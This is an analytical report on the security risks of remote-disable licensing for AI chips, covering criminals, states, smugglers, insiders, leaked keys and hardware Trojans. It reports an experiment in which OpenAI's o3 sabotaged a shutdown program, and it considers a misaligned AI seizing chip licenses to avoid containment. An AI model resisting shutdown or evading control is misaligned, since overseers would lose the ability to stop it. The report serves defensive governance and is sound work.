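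| Smuggler or state holding restricted chips | Use without a license | Physical | A mistake that all the chips share | $1 billion, or a state's laboratories | Export controls fail, but other owners' chips keep running |
| Supplier's government | Pressure on another country | Legal power over the authorizer | None needed | Laws and sanctions | Foreign chips stop, or the buyer gives in first |
| AI system acting without authorization | Keep running, or stop chips used against it | Any network or account it can reach | The authorizer's software and staff | Many copies working quickly | Anything from stolen computing time to an outage |

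### Where the adversary classes come from

Much of this analysis goes back to two reports from January 2024. *Secure, Governable Chips*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), distinguishes minimally, covertly and openly adversarial settings. CNAS uses "adversary" for anyone who tries to get around a control, including a company that merely wants to avoid a regulation. The right defense depends on the setting. A chip that shows permanent signs of tampering may be enough if inspectors can visit occasionally, but otherwise the chip has to resist tampering.

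*Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at the research organization RAND, examines the threats to such features, the routes an attacker might take and the protection against each. Petrie took from this work the priority of worrying most about attacks that are easy to repeat on thousands of chips. An attack that needs a month of expert work per chip will not yield enough chips to supply a data center.

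Ansari sorts attackers by their resources, while CNAS's labels describe how openly an attacker can work. Ordinary companies would mostly look for mistakes in firmware and license checks, and Ansari thinks current techniques can in principle stop these attacks. Well-funded non-state groups could also attack some chips physically, with equipment that anyone can buy. States have laboratories where they can take a chip apart and edit its circuits.

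Both scales are useful, because a rich attacker who has to stay hidden may be easier to deter than a poorer one who doesn't mind being discovered.

### A criminal group that wants a ransom

Ransomware gangs tend to target companies that many others depend on. In February 2024, one broke into Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims for much of the United States. The gang used stolen login details for a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity. Many hospitals and pharmacies could not bill insurers normally for weeks, and the parent company, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom.

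An authorizer for a deadman's switch would be a similar target. If a gang made the authorizer's servers unusable, the chips would stop as their licenses ran out, even if the gang never touched a chip or learned the signing key.

The earlier cost assumptions, a million busy chips worth $2 an hour each with staggered three-day licenses, give an idea of the pressure to pay. Owners would lose $48 million a day once every chip had stopped. Because the chips would stop gradually, the loss would be about $8 million on the first day, $24 million on the second and $40 million on the third. Owners might therefore decide on the first afternoon that paying a $22 million ransom would cost less than waiting.

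A gang would have little reason to destroy the key permanently, since victims pay to get something back. Petrie recommends storing keys in hardware security modules, devices that sign messages without revealing the key. These modules make the key hard to copy but don't protect the servers that pass requests to them. An authorizer with a separate backup site and staff who had practiced using it could recover without paying.

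An off command is less useful for this kind of extortion because the gang would have to steal the key or take over the system that uses it.

Criminals already make money by disabling central services and demanding a ransom. They might do the same to a service that authorizes AI chips to run, but this is conjecture because no such service exists yet.

### A hostile state that wants an outage

A state planning for a crisis would want to choose when to attack, so it would need to break in early and wait. There is good evidence that states do this. In February 2024, American security agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a hacking group they link to the Chinese government, had kept access to some infrastructure operators' networks for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt those services in a conflict, though only the access itself is documented. In the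 Viasat attack, which Western governments blame on Russia, hackers disabled equipment on the first day of the invasion of Ukraine.

If the chips had a shutdown command, a state with the signing key and a way to send them commands could turn them off at the start of a crisis. If commands could target individual chips, the state could perhaps turn off only those in certain countries.

A deadman's switch would make the attack slower and less selective. The state would have to destroy every copy of the authorizer's key or keep licenses from reaching the chips for days, which would give governments time to respond. If the state's own companies used licensed chips, those chips would stop too.

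A state capable of this might also be able to attack the power supply to data centers even without the remote-disable feature, but the feature could spread the danger much more widely. Power companies in different regions use different equipment and control rooms, whereas one authorizer might serve dozens of countries.

An intelligence service might also prefer to keep its access secret and use it for spying. Petrie's security goals cover this risk. They require that his blocks never let anyone stop legitimate work, and that the blocks never leak data or secretly alter a computation. An owner would notice a stopped chip much sooner than a slightly wrong result.

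No state is known to have remotely stopped a large number of AI chips. The individual steps of such an attack are plausible because states have stolen keys, stayed hidden in networks for years and sent destructive commands through management systems. It is unknown whether a state could combine these steps against a well-guarded authorizer.

### An owner who wants to free restricted chips

A smuggler or sanctioned state that already holds the chips has the opposite goal, which is to keep them running without permission. Demand for the chips is large. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites an estimate that over a million deliberately weakened Nvidia chips have reached China through gray markets since October 2022. It also repeats an allegation that Huawei used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from the Taiwanese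 manufacturer TSMC. Locks on Nvidia's products would not affect chips made to Huawei's own designs, so a state could use those chips instead of breaking the locks.

Petrie designed his security blocks with two levels of opponent in mind. The main one is a non-state organization with skilled hardware engineers, running a secret $1 billion project to unlock chips in large numbers. The more ambitious one is a state that has the chips and openly tries to unlock them. Such a state may have helped design or manufacture the chips, and it may know of unpublished weaknesses in encryption. These levels correspond closely to CNAS's covert and open settings.

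An attacker with $1 billion who wanted to unlock 10,000 chips, the smallest number that Petrie's design is meant to keep locked, could spend $100,000 per chip, or four times the H100's listed price. If each chip has 10,000 security blocks, that leaves $10 per block. The same money would buy 40,000 H100s at the list price, so the attack makes sense only for someone who cannot buy unlocked chips.

#### Why possession helps the attacker

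Someone who holds a chip can attack it as often as they like without anyone noticing. They can buy extra chips and ruin them for practice. They also control the power supply and every message that reaches the chip, so they can block an update that would fix a vulnerability. Petrie warns that a single flawed but signed firmware release could remain exploitable indefinitely on chips last updated before it. A hacker working from another country has none of these advantages and may lose access as soon as the victim notices.

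Some attacks leave the hardware intact. If an owner can change a chip's identity number, for example, one license might work on thousands of chips. Other attacks interfere with the meter that counts the chip's work, or with the mechanism that halts it. Petrie suggests using several meters and comparing their readings. A mismatch has to carry a penalty, such as losing the rest of the current license, or the owner could keep trying.

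Attackers with physical access to a chip can do more. They can make a circuit skip a check by briefly disturbing it with a laser or through the power supply. They can also discover a secret key by measuring the chip's power use, or rewire a circuit with a focused ion beam, a laboratory tool that cuts and deposits microscopic material. According to Ansari, the RAND report found that the H100's security features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Nvidia designed those features to protect cloud customers who share a machine, and CNAS makes a similar point about commercial chips in general.

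Possessing a chip helps an attacker most when many chips share a secret. The National Academies' *Beyond Spectre* (2019) records a workshop discussion of processor updates encrypted with a single key present in many processors. Participants heard that a sophisticated attacker might discover such a key. EntrySign later showed how much one shared key could harm AMD.

#### Why many independent checks raise the cost

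Independent checks help because an attacker who defeats one must still defeat the others. If an engineer has a 99.9 percent chance of disabling each security block, and any failure ruins the chip, the chance of disabling all 1,000 blocks is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. With 10,000 blocks, it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 22,000.

If a mistake does no harm, however, extra blocks only add work. At one minute per block, one machine would take about a week to unlock a chip with 10,000 blocks and about 190 years to unlock 10,000 such chips. A state with 100 machines could unlock them all in less than two years. The defense therefore requires attempts to be risky as well as numerous blocks.

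Petrie's design tries to make the security blocks hard to tamper with. Their transistors would sit right beside those that do the chip's essential work, so a clumsy edit would damage both. Each block would run its check at a random moment, which prevents one well-timed disturbance from fooling them all. A block that detected an attack could also cancel its remaining allowance. Petrie adds that the most common ion-beam tools are too coarse for the tiny features of the newest chips.

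Ansari doubts that all of this would fit into 40,000 transistors per block, because makers of smart cards and payment terminals have found such protections bulky. The doubt is reasonable, but larger blocks wouldn't rule out the design. If each block needed five times as many transistors, 10,000 blocks would use 2 billion, or 2.5 percent of the number in an H100.

A logical mistake shared by all the chips would be a more serious problem, because a state that found it would not need to edit 10,000 circuits. Ansari thinks even a state could not economically edit thousands of chips one at a time, and would do better to tamper with their design or manufacture.

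Tamper evidence would also lose most of its value if a government announced that it was unlocking its chips, because inspectors would already know about the tampering.

Researchers have shown that owners can defeat protections in some existing products, including the Tegra processor and the servers tested in *TEE.fail*. No one has tested Petrie's blocks in a real chip, so his claim that they would withstand a $1 billion project is still an engineering argument. CNAS suggests a public prize for finding hardware security flaws in today's AI chips, which would be a cheap way to learn how large the problem is.

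Unlocking the chips would mainly hurt the regulator, so this threat casts more doubt on the feature's effectiveness than on its safety. But a laboratory that studied the license check in order to remove it might also find a way to disable licensed chips elsewhere.

### The supplier's own government

A remote-disable feature can work as designed and still be a security risk to its buyer, because security includes availability, meaning that a system works when its user needs it. Suppose the United States withdraws the licenses for chips in a Warsaw data center. The chips would stop, as the American regulator intended, and a Polish hospital that depends on them would suffer an outage. Strong cryptography would make that outage harder to end.

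A deadman's switch, which disables chips unless their licenses are renewed, can give the supplier's government power even if the government never uses it. A country in a trade dispute would know that its data centers needed new licenses within days. The US government can already block future sales and updates, but buyers still have working machines and time to find another supplier. With a deadman's switch, it could also put pressure on buyers through the chips they already own.

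This is why Ansari calls the main objection to remote disablement "political, not technical", and rates the feature's political acceptance as speculative, the lowest level on a four-step feasibility scale. Ansari also notes that the popular comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency is limited, because countries consent to the agency's nuclear inspections and it cannot switch off their reactors remotely.

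Ansari mostly supports this view with other researchers' work, including a report of resistance from countries that fear American dominance and "AI protectionism". Governments' actions are better evidence. China's moves against the H20 suggest that it takes the threat of a shutdown seriously, although it also wants to help its own chipmakers.

European governments have not yet had to decide whether to accept licensed AI chips, but they have faced similar worries about other equipment. In March 2025, after the United States suspended military aid to Ukraine, Portugal's defense minister, Nuno Melo, questioned whether his country should buy American F-35 fighter jets, citing the risk of restrictions on maintenance and parts. Other Europeans speculated that the jets might have a hidden "kill switch", which the Pentagon denied.

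Europeans have had the same worry about Chinese products. Later in 2025 Ruter, Oslo's public transport authority, tested an electric bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong. It found that Yutong could access the bus's battery and power controls over the mobile network, and concluded that the company could in theory stop the bus. Ruter reported no sign that Yutong had ever done so, but it announced stricter security requirements for future purchases.

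These reactions suggest that many European buyers would object to a lock on their AI chips, though they might buy the chips anyway. Denmark ordered 16 more F-35s in October 2025, while President Trump was still demanding control of Greenland, a Danish territory. A country without a good alternative may accept a dependence it dislikes. China has more freedom to refuse because it has a domestic chip industry.

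It is hard to judge how likely abuse is. A government that disabled an ally's computers would hurt its own chipmakers, because their other customers would start looking for replacements. This is a strong deterrent in normal times, but buyers worry that it might sometimes fail.

### An AI system acting without authorization

In their 2024 paper on computing power, Sastry and colleagues warned that an attacker might manipulate a remote-disable mechanism to shut down computing infrastructure. The possible attackers they listed included autonomous AI systems that are *misaligned*, meaning that they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such a shutdown could cause harm ranging from large financial losses to danger to people. They thought remote enforcement might be justified only if the expected harm from AI was extremely high, and then only for narrow uses, such as when a very fast response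 is needed.

Such a system might want licenses to keep its own chips running, or to stop chips that people were using to detect or contain it. Because it could not drill into a chip or guess a signature, it would have to compromise the authorizer's computers or deceive the authorizer's staff, as the criminals and the hostile state would.

The feature is also meant to defend against this attacker. Petrie thinks an off-switch would be especially valuable if an AI company discovered that its usual methods were producing systems that seek power. Once the authorizer stopped signing licenses, a runaway system would lose the use of its licensed chips within days. But a basic license only allows a chip to work and doesn't restrict which programs it runs. An AI system that misused chips in a properly licensed data center would keep receiving licenses until somebody noticed.

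Experiments provide limited evidence that AI models might resist being shut down. In 2025 the nonprofit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of math problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they finished. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The program was an ordinary file that o3 could overwrite, and a signature check in a chip's circuits would be much harder to bypass.

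There is better evidence that AI systems have the skill to hack. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese government had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 organizations. A few of the break-ins succeeded. People chose the targets, so the campaign is little evidence of what an AI system would attempt without them. An unauthorized attack by an AI system on a chip authorizer remains conjecture.

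AI has already made some software flaws cheaper to find, which helps every kind of attacker. In the August 2025 final of the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US military's research agency DARPA, the competing AI systems found 54 of the flaws that the organizers had planted in open-source software, more than three quarters of them, along with 18 real flaws. The average cost was about $152 per task. Models have improved considerably since then, so the same work probably costs less in 2026. But the contestants had the source code, while someone attacking a chip may first have to extract its firmware and then needs the chip to test any attack. The competition therefore does not show how much it would cost to find a flaw in an AI chip's firmware. Manufacturers can use the same tools to search their own code, which they already have. This is most useful before production, because a flaw found in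 a boot ROM afterwards may be impossible to repair.

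## What could insiders and compromised suppliers do?

A single trusted employee or supplier could hide a flaw in every chip of a given model, or leak the key that controls them all. Leaked keys are better documented than hidden flaws. Companies or researchers disclosed at least one serious theft or leak of a signing key every year from 2022 to 2025, and most of these resulted from hacking or carelessness rather than proven betrayal. Researchers have built malicious circuits (*hardware Trojans*) that worked in the laboratory, but nobody has publicly confirmed one in an AI chip on sale.

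### The people between design and use

Circuit designers describe what a chip should do in a specialized programming language, often using ready-made design blocks bought from other companies. A back-end team turns the description into a layout, a map of every transistor and wire, and a factory called a foundry prints the layout in silicon. Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016) note in *A2* that different teams usually handle each step, even within one company, and that a rogue engineer at any step could tamper with the chip. A chip with a remote-disable feature would also depend on the people who write its firmware, guard its keys and approve its licenses.

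| Who | What they could do alone | What trace it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit designer | Weaken the license check or hide a command in every chip | An edit in the design records, under the designer's account |
| Supplier of a design block | Hide a flaw in a block that several chipmakers buy | The flaw itself, in files that the buyer may be unable to read |
| Foundry engineer | Alter the layout before the factory prints it | A difference between the chip and its design |
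| Firmware engineer | Put a flaw in an update that the company then signs | An edit in the code's history, and the signed file |
| Key custodian | Copy the key, or sign something false with it | An entry in the signing log, or nothing if they copied a backup |
| License clerk | License smuggled chips, or refuse honest owners | A record of each decision, and complaints from refused owners |
| Government official | Order the authorizer to stop chips or hand over location data | An order, which may be secret, and the stopped chips |

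The circuit designer has the most power, because a change made during design reaches every chip and looks like part of the intended design. But colleagues test and review the design for months before production, so the designer needs a flaw that they will miss or mistake for an accident. A foundry engineer knows less about what each circuit is for, but fewer people check the work afterwards.

If one company sold the same security block to Nvidia, AMD and Google, one of its engineers could weaken the license check in all of their chips. Petrie says adding his security blocks would be routine, because modern chips already contain many bought-in blocks. The foundry poses a similar risk, since one company, TSMC, is the dominant maker of AI chips, according to O'Gara and colleagues.

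A firmware engineer could disable a chip's controls by accident. Nvidia's staff switched off the company's cryptocurrency-mining limiter by releasing the wrong driver. A company can usually find out who changed a line of code, but a clever saboteur would make the change look like an ordinary mistake.

Phone companies have employed people whose job resembles that of a license clerk for AI chips, a role that does not exist yet. American carriers used to lock the phones they sold at a discount to keep customers from switching to a rival network, and call-center staff could unlock them on request. From 2012 to 2017, Muhammad Fahd bribed AT&T employees in Washington State to unlock phones for ineligible customers. When AT&T changed its unlocking system, he paid employees to install malware on the company's computers so that he could continue from outside. According to the US Justice Department,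 the scheme unlocked about 1.9 million phones and cost AT&T more than $200 million. One employee received $428,500 over five years.

An AI chip costs far more than a phone, so a smuggler could afford larger bribes. If a clerk licensed 10,000 smuggled chips, the smuggler would not need to defeat any security blocks. Each fraudulent license would leave a record, but auditors would detect the fraud only if they noticed that the chips' registered owner did not exist or no longer had them.

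A government official might be able to misuse the feature without breaking any rules, as the Warsaw data center case showed, but some officials do break the rules. In 2013 the NSA's inspector general reported 12 proven cases over a decade in which staff had deliberately misused the agency's surveillance systems, in several cases to spy on current or former partners. Fewer people would probably be tempted to misuse a register of chip locations for personal reasons, but its data would be valuable to competitors and investors.

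Two people working together can often hide what one could not. A designer who told a foundry engineer which wires to alter would save the engineer much of the work of identifying them, and a clerk could cooperate with the auditor who checks the clerk's decisions. The US standards agency NIST published a white paper on collusion in the chip supply chain in October 2025, which *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites.

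### Employees, and outsiders with their access

An outsider who steals an engineer's password can do much of what the engineer can, and the logs will show the engineer's name. This is partly why investigators could not establish whether an insider had helped in the Athens wiretapping case, and why it is still unclear who altered Juniper's code.

Insiders and outside hackers call for different defenses. Better login security can keep out a hacker, but it doesn't stop a custodian with authorized access. Requiring two people to approve each signature can stop one dishonest employee, but it may fail if a hacker has taken over the computer they both use. Insiders also risk prison in their own country, while a foreign intelligence officer with a stolen password risks very little.

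Outside attackers can also recruit insiders. In March 2022 Microsoft reported that Lapsus$, an extortion group, had advertised for employees at other companies who would sell their login details or approve the group's login requests. The group had broken into Nvidia a month earlier.

### How signing keys escape

Lapsus$ said it had taken about a terabyte of Nvidia's data. Its demands included that Nvidia remove the mining limiter from its graphics cards, and it began to publish the files when the company did not comply. The files included two certificates, with their private keys, that Nvidia had used to sign Windows software and drivers. One had expired in 2014 and the other in 2018, but Windows still accepted drivers signed with them to support older hardware. Within days, researchers found malware signed with the stolen certificates. Microsoft said administrators could set Windows to block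 such drivers. The stolen keys could not be used to sign the firmware that Nvidia's chips check at startup, and there is no public evidence that the firmware key leaked.

| Disclosed | Whose key | How it got out | Publicly known misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Nvidia | Extortion group | Signed malware |
| 2022 | Lenovo and others | Someone posted it on GitHub | None |
| 2023 | MSI | Ransomware group | None |
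| 2023 | Microsoft | Chinese spies, by an unknown route | Theft of government email |
| 2024 | American Megatrends (PKfail) | Probably a manufacturer's employee | None |
| 2025 | Clevo | The company's own update package | None |

The Microsoft case caused the most proven harm. In 2023 Storm-0558, a hacking group that Microsoft links to China, obtained a key that Microsoft used to sign login tokens for personal accounts. A token identifies a logged-in user to a service, and with the key the hackers could forge one for any user. Because of a separate mistake, Microsoft's email service for organizations also accepted these tokens. The hackers read mail at 22 organizations, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel. The victims included Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce, whose department would administer the Chip Security Act.

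Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it by 2021, but after an outage it had stopped replacing these keys by hand. It learned of the theft only after the State Department noticed unusual access to its mail and told the company. Microsoft first suggested that the hackers had found the key in a file saved after a computer crash, then admitted that it had found no such file containing the key. If one of the world's largest software companies cannot work out how it lost a key, a new authorizer may not be able to either.

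#### Firmware keys fixed in fuses

The other four cases involve the firmware that starts a computer, and they more closely resemble a hard-coded access point. Many PCs use Intel's Boot Guard, which checks their startup firmware much as the H100 checks its own. The fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key is stored in fuses that can be set only once, so the manufacturer cannot easily switch to another key if the private one leaks.

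*Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management* (Matrosov and Pagani, 2025) lists several such leaks. In October 2022 a GitHub user published 6 gigabytes of firmware data, including five private Boot Guard keys. The leak affected 47 products from Lenovo, Supermicro and Intel, and it is still unclear whether the user made a mistake or meant harm. In April 2023 a ransomware group called Money Message attacked the Taiwanese computer maker MSI and released a 1.5-terabyte archive. The archive contained four Boot Guard keys for 116 devices, 27 keys for signing the firmware of 57 products, and an Intel key that affected 14 devices from several manufacturers.

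Clevo, another Taiwanese company, builds laptops that other brands sell. It left two private Boot Guard keys in a firmware update that anyone could download. Matrosov and Pagani found 15 firmware files for Gigabyte computers that relied on those keys. CERT/CC's *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard* (2025), a notice from an American center that coordinates vulnerability reports, warned that an attacker able to write to a computer's firmware storage could use the keys to sign and install malicious firmware. By mid-October 2025 Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the update but had not announced a remedy for computers already in use.

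Matrosov and Pagani searched firmware released up to 2025 and still found files that depended on keys from the earlier leaks. The affected companies could not simply abandon those keys, because computers already in use would accept only them. An authorizer whose public key was built into a chip's circuits would have the same problem if the matching private key were stolen.

#### A test key in products on sale

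PKfail, a security flaw disclosed in July 2024, arose because many computer makers shipped products with a test key. The key controls Secure Boot, which restricts what software a computer may load before its operating system. It came in sample code from American Megatrends, a firmware company. The makers were supposed to replace it with their own, and its label included the words "DO NOT TRUST".

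In *PKfail*, the security company Binarly, where Matrosov and Pagani work, traced one private key to a public GitHub page, where a manufacturer's employee had apparently posted it. A four-character password protected the file. Binarly found untrusted test keys in more than 10 percent of the firmware files it collected, covering almost 900 types of device. The files dated from May 2012 to June 2024. TechSpot's *PKfail security flaw far more extensive* reported that later searches also found the keys in medical devices, cash machines and voting machines.

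CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) calls the keys hard-coded, but manufacturers could replace them with a firmware update, unlike the fingerprints that Boot Guard keeps in fuses. The disclosure helped. The share of new firmware with the test keys fell sharply afterwards, and by May 2025 Matrosov and Pagani had found none in devices released that year. Older machines improved more slowly. Binarly let people upload firmware for a free check, and 791 of the first 10,095 files contained an untrusted key, according to the conference slides *PKfail* (LABScon, 2024).

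In 2024 Binarly found a related problem at Supermicro, which builds many of the servers that hold AI chips. The company had signed firmware for some servers' management controllers with a key also labeled "DO NOT TRUST". Supermicro replied that the key had not leaked and that it guarded test keys as carefully as production keys. That may be true, but the label suggests that whoever created the key did not intend it for production use.

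#### How long a signature lasts

The most recent case involves old signatures, not a leaked key. Microsoft signs small startup programs called shims so that computers with Secure Boot can run Linux. In 2026 the security company ESET found 11 signed shims, some many years old, with flaws that let an attacker bypass Secure Boot. An attacker could copy one onto a computer that had never used it. Microsoft blocked the 11 shims in June, and the certificate behind them expired later that month. But according to Help Net Security's *No one knows how many old shims can still bypass UEFI* (2026), computers ignore the expiration date and keep trusting anything signed with the certificate until an update revokes that trust.

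Expired Nvidia certificates worked for a similar reason. A license for an AI chip would be safer in this respect because it runs out, while signed firmware stays valid indefinitely unless the designers add a time limit.

#### How often it happens

Six disclosed cases in four years is 1.5 a year, which would match the 1 percent yearly risk assumed in the earlier cost calculation if about 150 organizations held comparable keys. Many more than 150 companies sign software, which suggests the average risk is lower. But these six are only well-known examples, and some thefts never come to light. An authorizer's key would also be a more attractive target than a laptop maker's, though its owner would presumably guard it better than Clevo did.

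None of the six cases is proven to involve an insider deliberately stealing a key. Employees' mistakes caused at least two, and outsiders caused three. The cases may understate the danger from dishonest staff, who can copy a file without leaving the kind of ransom note that makes extortion cases public.

### How small a hardware Trojan can be

A hardware Trojan usually has a trigger that responds to a rare event and a payload that then does the damage. The rarer the event, the less likely a tester is to set the Trojan off by accident.

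Yang and colleagues studied how little a dishonest foundry would need to add to a chip to insert a Trojan. They assumed the attacker had only the finished layout and could not enlarge the chip or move its parts. Their Trojan, A2, needed as little as one extra gate, which is about the smallest unit of logic on a chip. A conventional digital version with the same purpose took 91 standard cells, the ready-made building blocks of digital circuits.

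They then had a simple processor manufactured with the Trojan inside. A2 took up less than 0.08 percent of the chip's area. A program written to trigger the Trojan gained full control of the processor, although it was supposed to have only restricted access. The attack worked on all 10 chips they tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary test programs never set it off. Measuring the chip's power use would not have exposed the Trojan either, because it drew at most an estimated half a microwatt, less than the normal variation between measurements.

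The experiment is limited evidence about foundries because the researchers made the layout themselves from an open-source processor design, so they knew which wires mattered. A foundry engineer would have to work this out from an unlabeled layout. Yang and colleagues think standard engineering software makes this possible. They also think larger processors would offer more places to hide a Trojan, but they did not test a larger processor. An attacker would also need a way to run the triggering program, which is easy for a cloud customer but harder for someone with no access to the machine.

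To unlock an AI chip with Petrie's design, a foundry engineer would have to insert a Trojan that alters most of the chip's thousands of security blocks. Disabling the chip might take only one well-placed gate, since a single circuit that gives wrong answers can spoil the whole calculation. That gate could be anywhere on the chip, so a dishonest foundry could build in a secret shutdown even if the chip had no official remote-disable feature. An official feature would, however, give a saboteur a convenient circuit to copy or connect to.

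### How well microscopes find changes

Yang and colleagues doubted that inspectors could spot A2 even with an electron microscope, because the extra gate looks almost the same as its neighbors. But Endres Puschner and colleagues later compared microscope images of four chips with their design files, one standard cell at a time. This method would reveal an added gate if the design showed an empty space there.

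Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a team tested Trojan detection on chips that one member, Thorben Moos, had designed for earlier research. The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so Moos made small changes to the design files instead, which produced the same kind of mismatch between chip and design. Without knowing what or where the changes were, his colleagues ground down the chips, took several thousand images of the lowest layers and used software to compare them with the files.

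They found 37 of the 40 changes. The chips came from four generations of manufacturing technology, labeled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers, where a smaller number means smaller transistors. All three misses were on the 28-nanometer chip, where a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. They found every change on the 65-nanometer chip, which came from the same generation that Yang and colleagues had used for A2.

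AI chips are harder to inspect than the chips in the study. According to Petrie, their makers use technology below 7 nanometers, several generations beyond the most advanced chip studied. AI chips are also much larger. The software raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly 1 in 3,000. If an H100 had 4 billion standard cells, a guess based on its 80 billion transistors, the same rate would produce about 1.3 million false alarms. Inspectors could remove many of them by imaging a second chip, because dust rarely lands in the same place on both.

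Better microscopes and clean rooms would help detect Trojans, as the Bochum team says. But some Trojans change only the chemical treatment of existing transistors, without adding gates or wires. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting this kind costs 16 times as much as an inspection that stops at the wiring.

### How many chips to inspect

Imaging destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample. Petrie recommends this kind of sampling for his security blocks. How large the sample must be depends on how many chips the attacker has altered.

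Suppose that a fraction *p* of the chips contain a Trojan and that imaging catches every altered chip it examines. The chance that one random chip is clean is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* random chips are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence of finding at least one altered chip, this has to be no more than 0.05, which gives

*n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

Inspectors need a sample of 299 chips if 1 percent are altered, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are. At the H100's listed price of $25,000, the chips alone would cost about $7.5 million and $75 million, respectively.

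Perfect detection is an optimistic assumption. If imaging caught 92.5 percent of altered chips, the Bochum team's overall success rate, the first sample would have to grow only from 299 to 323 chips. But a larger sample helps only if the misses are random. If the microscope cannot reveal the Trojan, inspectors will miss it in every chip.

A foundry would also find it awkward to alter just 1 percent of its chips, because a change to the masks appears in every chip made from them afterwards. Inspectors might then need to test only one chip from each mask set. An attacker who pays for a separate small batch and sends it to one customer is more worrying. If 50 of a million chips were altered, inspectors sampling at random would need to test about 60,000 to be 95 percent sure of finding one. The customer could find one far more easily by testing a few chips from its own delivery.

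### When the design itself contains the flaw

Imaging shows whether the foundry followed the design. If a circuit designer or a block supplier put the flaw in the design, all 299 chips would match the reference, because the reference contains the same flaw. Comparing more chips or using a better microscope would not help.

Someone has to examine the design instead, and Petrie recommends an audit of the final version as well as the imaging. An audit would miss anything the foundry added later, and imaging is useful only if the inspectors use the files that the auditors approved.

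An audit is more practical for the license check than for the whole chip. The signature circuit in each of Petrie's security blocks has about 9,000 gates and performs one narrow function, so engineers could specify exactly what it should do and use software to prove that it does nothing else. Nobody can do this for the 80 billion transistors of an H100. A designer who wanted to hide a shutdown command would therefore put it outside the security blocks, where auditors would have to look for it without knowing what it did.

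## Which designs lower the risk, and at what cost?

A design that can report on a chip but cannot disable it lowers the risk most, because someone who steals its keys gains no control over working chips. The drawback is that it cannot disable smuggled chips either. If a government insists on a remote-disable feature, it can reduce the danger by dividing control among independent key holders and making the chip's public key replaceable, although every safeguard makes some other failure more likely.

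| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | Failure it may worsen |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting without disabling | A mass shutdown | Smuggled chips keep running |
| Slowing instead of stopping | Complete loss of a service | Smugglers keep part of each chip's value |
| Long license periods | An authorizer's outage stops chips | A forbidden training run continues for longer |
| Separate keys for batches | One theft affects every chip | With more keys to guard, a theft is more likely |
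| Quorum | One custodian is dishonest or hacked | Too few custodians are able or willing to sign |
| Offline backup key | Someone steals or destroys the everyday key | Someone steals the more powerful backup |
| Several independent designs | One flaw unlocks every chip | One flaw stops honest owners' chips |
| Published designs | A backdoor stays hidden | Attackers can study the design too |
| Owner's veto | A forged or abusive order takes effect | A smuggler rejects a genuine order |
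| Exemptions for safety-critical uses | A shutdown harms patients | Smugglers claim the exemption |
| End date | An old key stays dangerous | Old smuggled chips become free to use |

### Weaker powers and longer deadlines

Slowing a chip to half speed instead of shutting it down limits the harm from a stolen key or a wrongful refusal, because the owner can still use the chip. In the earlier cost example, three days at half speed would cost an owner $72 per chip instead of $144. But a smuggler with 10,000 slowed chips would still have the computing power of 5,000. RAND's proposed cut to 1 percent would leave the smuggler with the equivalent of 100 chips, but for a hospital it would be hardly better than a shutdown.

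How long a license should last depends on what the regulator wants to prevent. Someone who smuggles a chip with a 90-day license gets at most 90 days of use from it, about 5 percent of a five-year working life, so shorter licenses would add little to export controls. But a 90-day license is too long to stop a dangerous training run.

Early renewal also helps. If chips renew a 30-day license halfway through, each one always has at least 15 days left, so a two-week outage at the authorizer stops none of them as long as they stay powered.

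*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that each license could specify the oldest firmware version it accepts. The length of a license would then also limit how long an owner could put off a security update. For isolated data centers, it proposes bringing licenses in through a data diode, a link that physically carries data in only one direction. A data diode would work for a license tied to a serial number, but not for Petrie's security blocks, which have to send out a random number first.

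An end date for the license requirement would limit how long a stolen key or a design mistake poses a risk. A law could end the requirement after six years, but the licensing circuit would remain, so the chip itself would have to stop requiring licenses. That would take a clock or counter that the owner cannot advance. Regulators would lose little, since a six-year-old AI chip is far behind the newest chips, and owners could keep using their chips after the end date even if the authorizer closed down.

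### Splitting the key

A *quorum* rule requires several key holders to agree before a license or command is valid. Suppose three custodians each have an independent 1 percent chance per year that a thief gets their key. If any two keys are enough, the chance that thieves get at least two is

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003.

The yearly risk falls from 1 percent with a single custodian to about 0.03 percent, which is 34 times lower.

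This calculation fails if one cause can expose several keys. Suppose all three custodians use the same key-storage device, and a flaw in it adds a 0.5 percent chance of exposing every key at once. The total risk is then about 0.53 percent, which makes the quorum less than twice as safe as a single custodian.

Something similar happened in February 2025, when hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit. Several people had to sign each transfer from the exchange's wallet, but they all checked transfers through the same web software. The hackers altered that software, so each signer approved a transfer that looked routine.

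A chip authorizer could be tricked in the same way. In the earlier example, it had to sign about 23,000 licenses a second, too many for people to review. If the custodians' computers all relied on one list of approved chips, a corrupt clerk could get every signature needed by adding a smuggler's chips to it.

A stricter quorum also makes it more likely that nothing can be signed, because custodians can lose their keys or refuse to sign. The table is based on the assumption that each of three custodians has a 1 percent yearly chance of having their key stolen and a separate 1 percent chance of losing it.

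| Keys required | Chance that thieves get enough keys | Chance that too few keys remain |
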